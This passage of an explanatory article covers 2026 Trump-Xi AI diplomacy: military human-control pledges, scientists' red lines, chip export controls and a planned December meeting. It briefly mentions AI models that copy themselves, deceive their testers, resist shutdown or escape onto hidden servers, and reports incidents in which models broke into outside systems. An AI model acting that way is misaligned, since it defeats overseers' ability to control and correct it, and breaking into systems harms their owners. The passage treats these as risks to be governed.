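| No AI authority over nuclear launches | Global Call organisers | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both readouts, November 2024 |
| No killing without meaningful human control | Global Call organisers | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview |

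The two governments have come closest to agreement on military limits, which the Beijing scientists left out. The scientists mostly addressed what an AI system should never be able to do, while the presidents have addressed which decisions a human should make. A country could keep humans in charge of all its missiles and still let its companies release a model that can copy itself, help design pathogens and deceive its testers.

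This is partly because the military limits are promises about a government's own conduct. Xi can order his generals to keep a person in the chain of command without consulting Alibaba, and Trump can do the same without persuading Anthropic. A limit on capability would require both of them to regulate companies they want to win. It would also need far more technical detail than two leaders can settle in one meeting.

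"Human control" could in principle cover the scientists' red lines on AI systems copying themselves and seeking power. A general takes the phrase to mean that an officer approves the strike, while Bengio or Yao takes it to mean that people can still shut the system down if it resists. In the scientists' sense, a model that had escaped onto servers nobody could find would be outside human control even if no weapon were connected to it. Xi's wording allows both meanings, so it is easy to repeat but gives a regulator nothing to enforce.

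The most surprising omission is weapons of mass destruction. Xi spoke in September of jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, and Trump's proposal at the UN concerned biological weapons. Yet no official account of their meetings mentions AI and biology together. One possible reason is that a serious rule would burden Chinese companies that publish their models, and might also require American companies to show their tests to someone in Beijing.

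### Optimists, sceptics and chips

Hardly anyone expected more than this. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible. Welch also had low expectations before the September summit, because the two countries have different priorities, politics and business models, but he thought they should start building the channels they would need when the dangers became harder to ignore. That argument holds even if neither leader is sincere about safety, because officials who already know whom to call will respond faster in a crisis.

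Optimists can also point to how quickly events have moved. At the start of 2026, the two governments had no official talks on AI. By the end of November, they had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, and both leaders were publicly saying that AI carried shared risks. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was also a modest achievement, and the two governments signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests two months later. But they had already been negotiating about tests for years, whereas the United States and China have not begun to negotiate about what AI models may do.

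The sceptics' best evidence is that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The new rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while developing their own. After the September summit, ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) had already reported analysts' view that competition overshadowed the shared risk.

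Chip controls don't rule out an agreement by themselves. Throughout the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union, yet Washington still signed treaties with Moscow on nuclear tests, missiles and missile defence. Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting, and in the Chinese readout he asked for more coordination on AI and did not mention chips. But controls may make verification harder in the long run, because a monitoring scheme designed around Nvidia's chips would reveal less as China came to rely more on its own.

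The controls also reflect a deeper disagreement about what makes AI safe. Bessent argued in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. If he is right, slowing China down makes AI safer, and a limit that bound both countries equally would remove the main protection. Most of the scientists' red lines rest on the opposite assumption, that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous whoever builds it. The summer's incidents support the scientists, since most of the models known to have broken into outside systems were American. Bessent could reply that the incidents do not show a Chinese lead would be any safer.

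He also said that keeping humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". That may explain why the two governments could discuss it. Unlike a promise not to build models with certain abilities, a promise not to let AI start a war leaves each side free to build the best models it can.

Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade is likely to take up most of their time, because they have yet to settle tariff cuts and the future of their truce. They could clear up the confusion about military AI quite easily by publishing the same sentence in both readouts, as Biden and Xi did in Lima.
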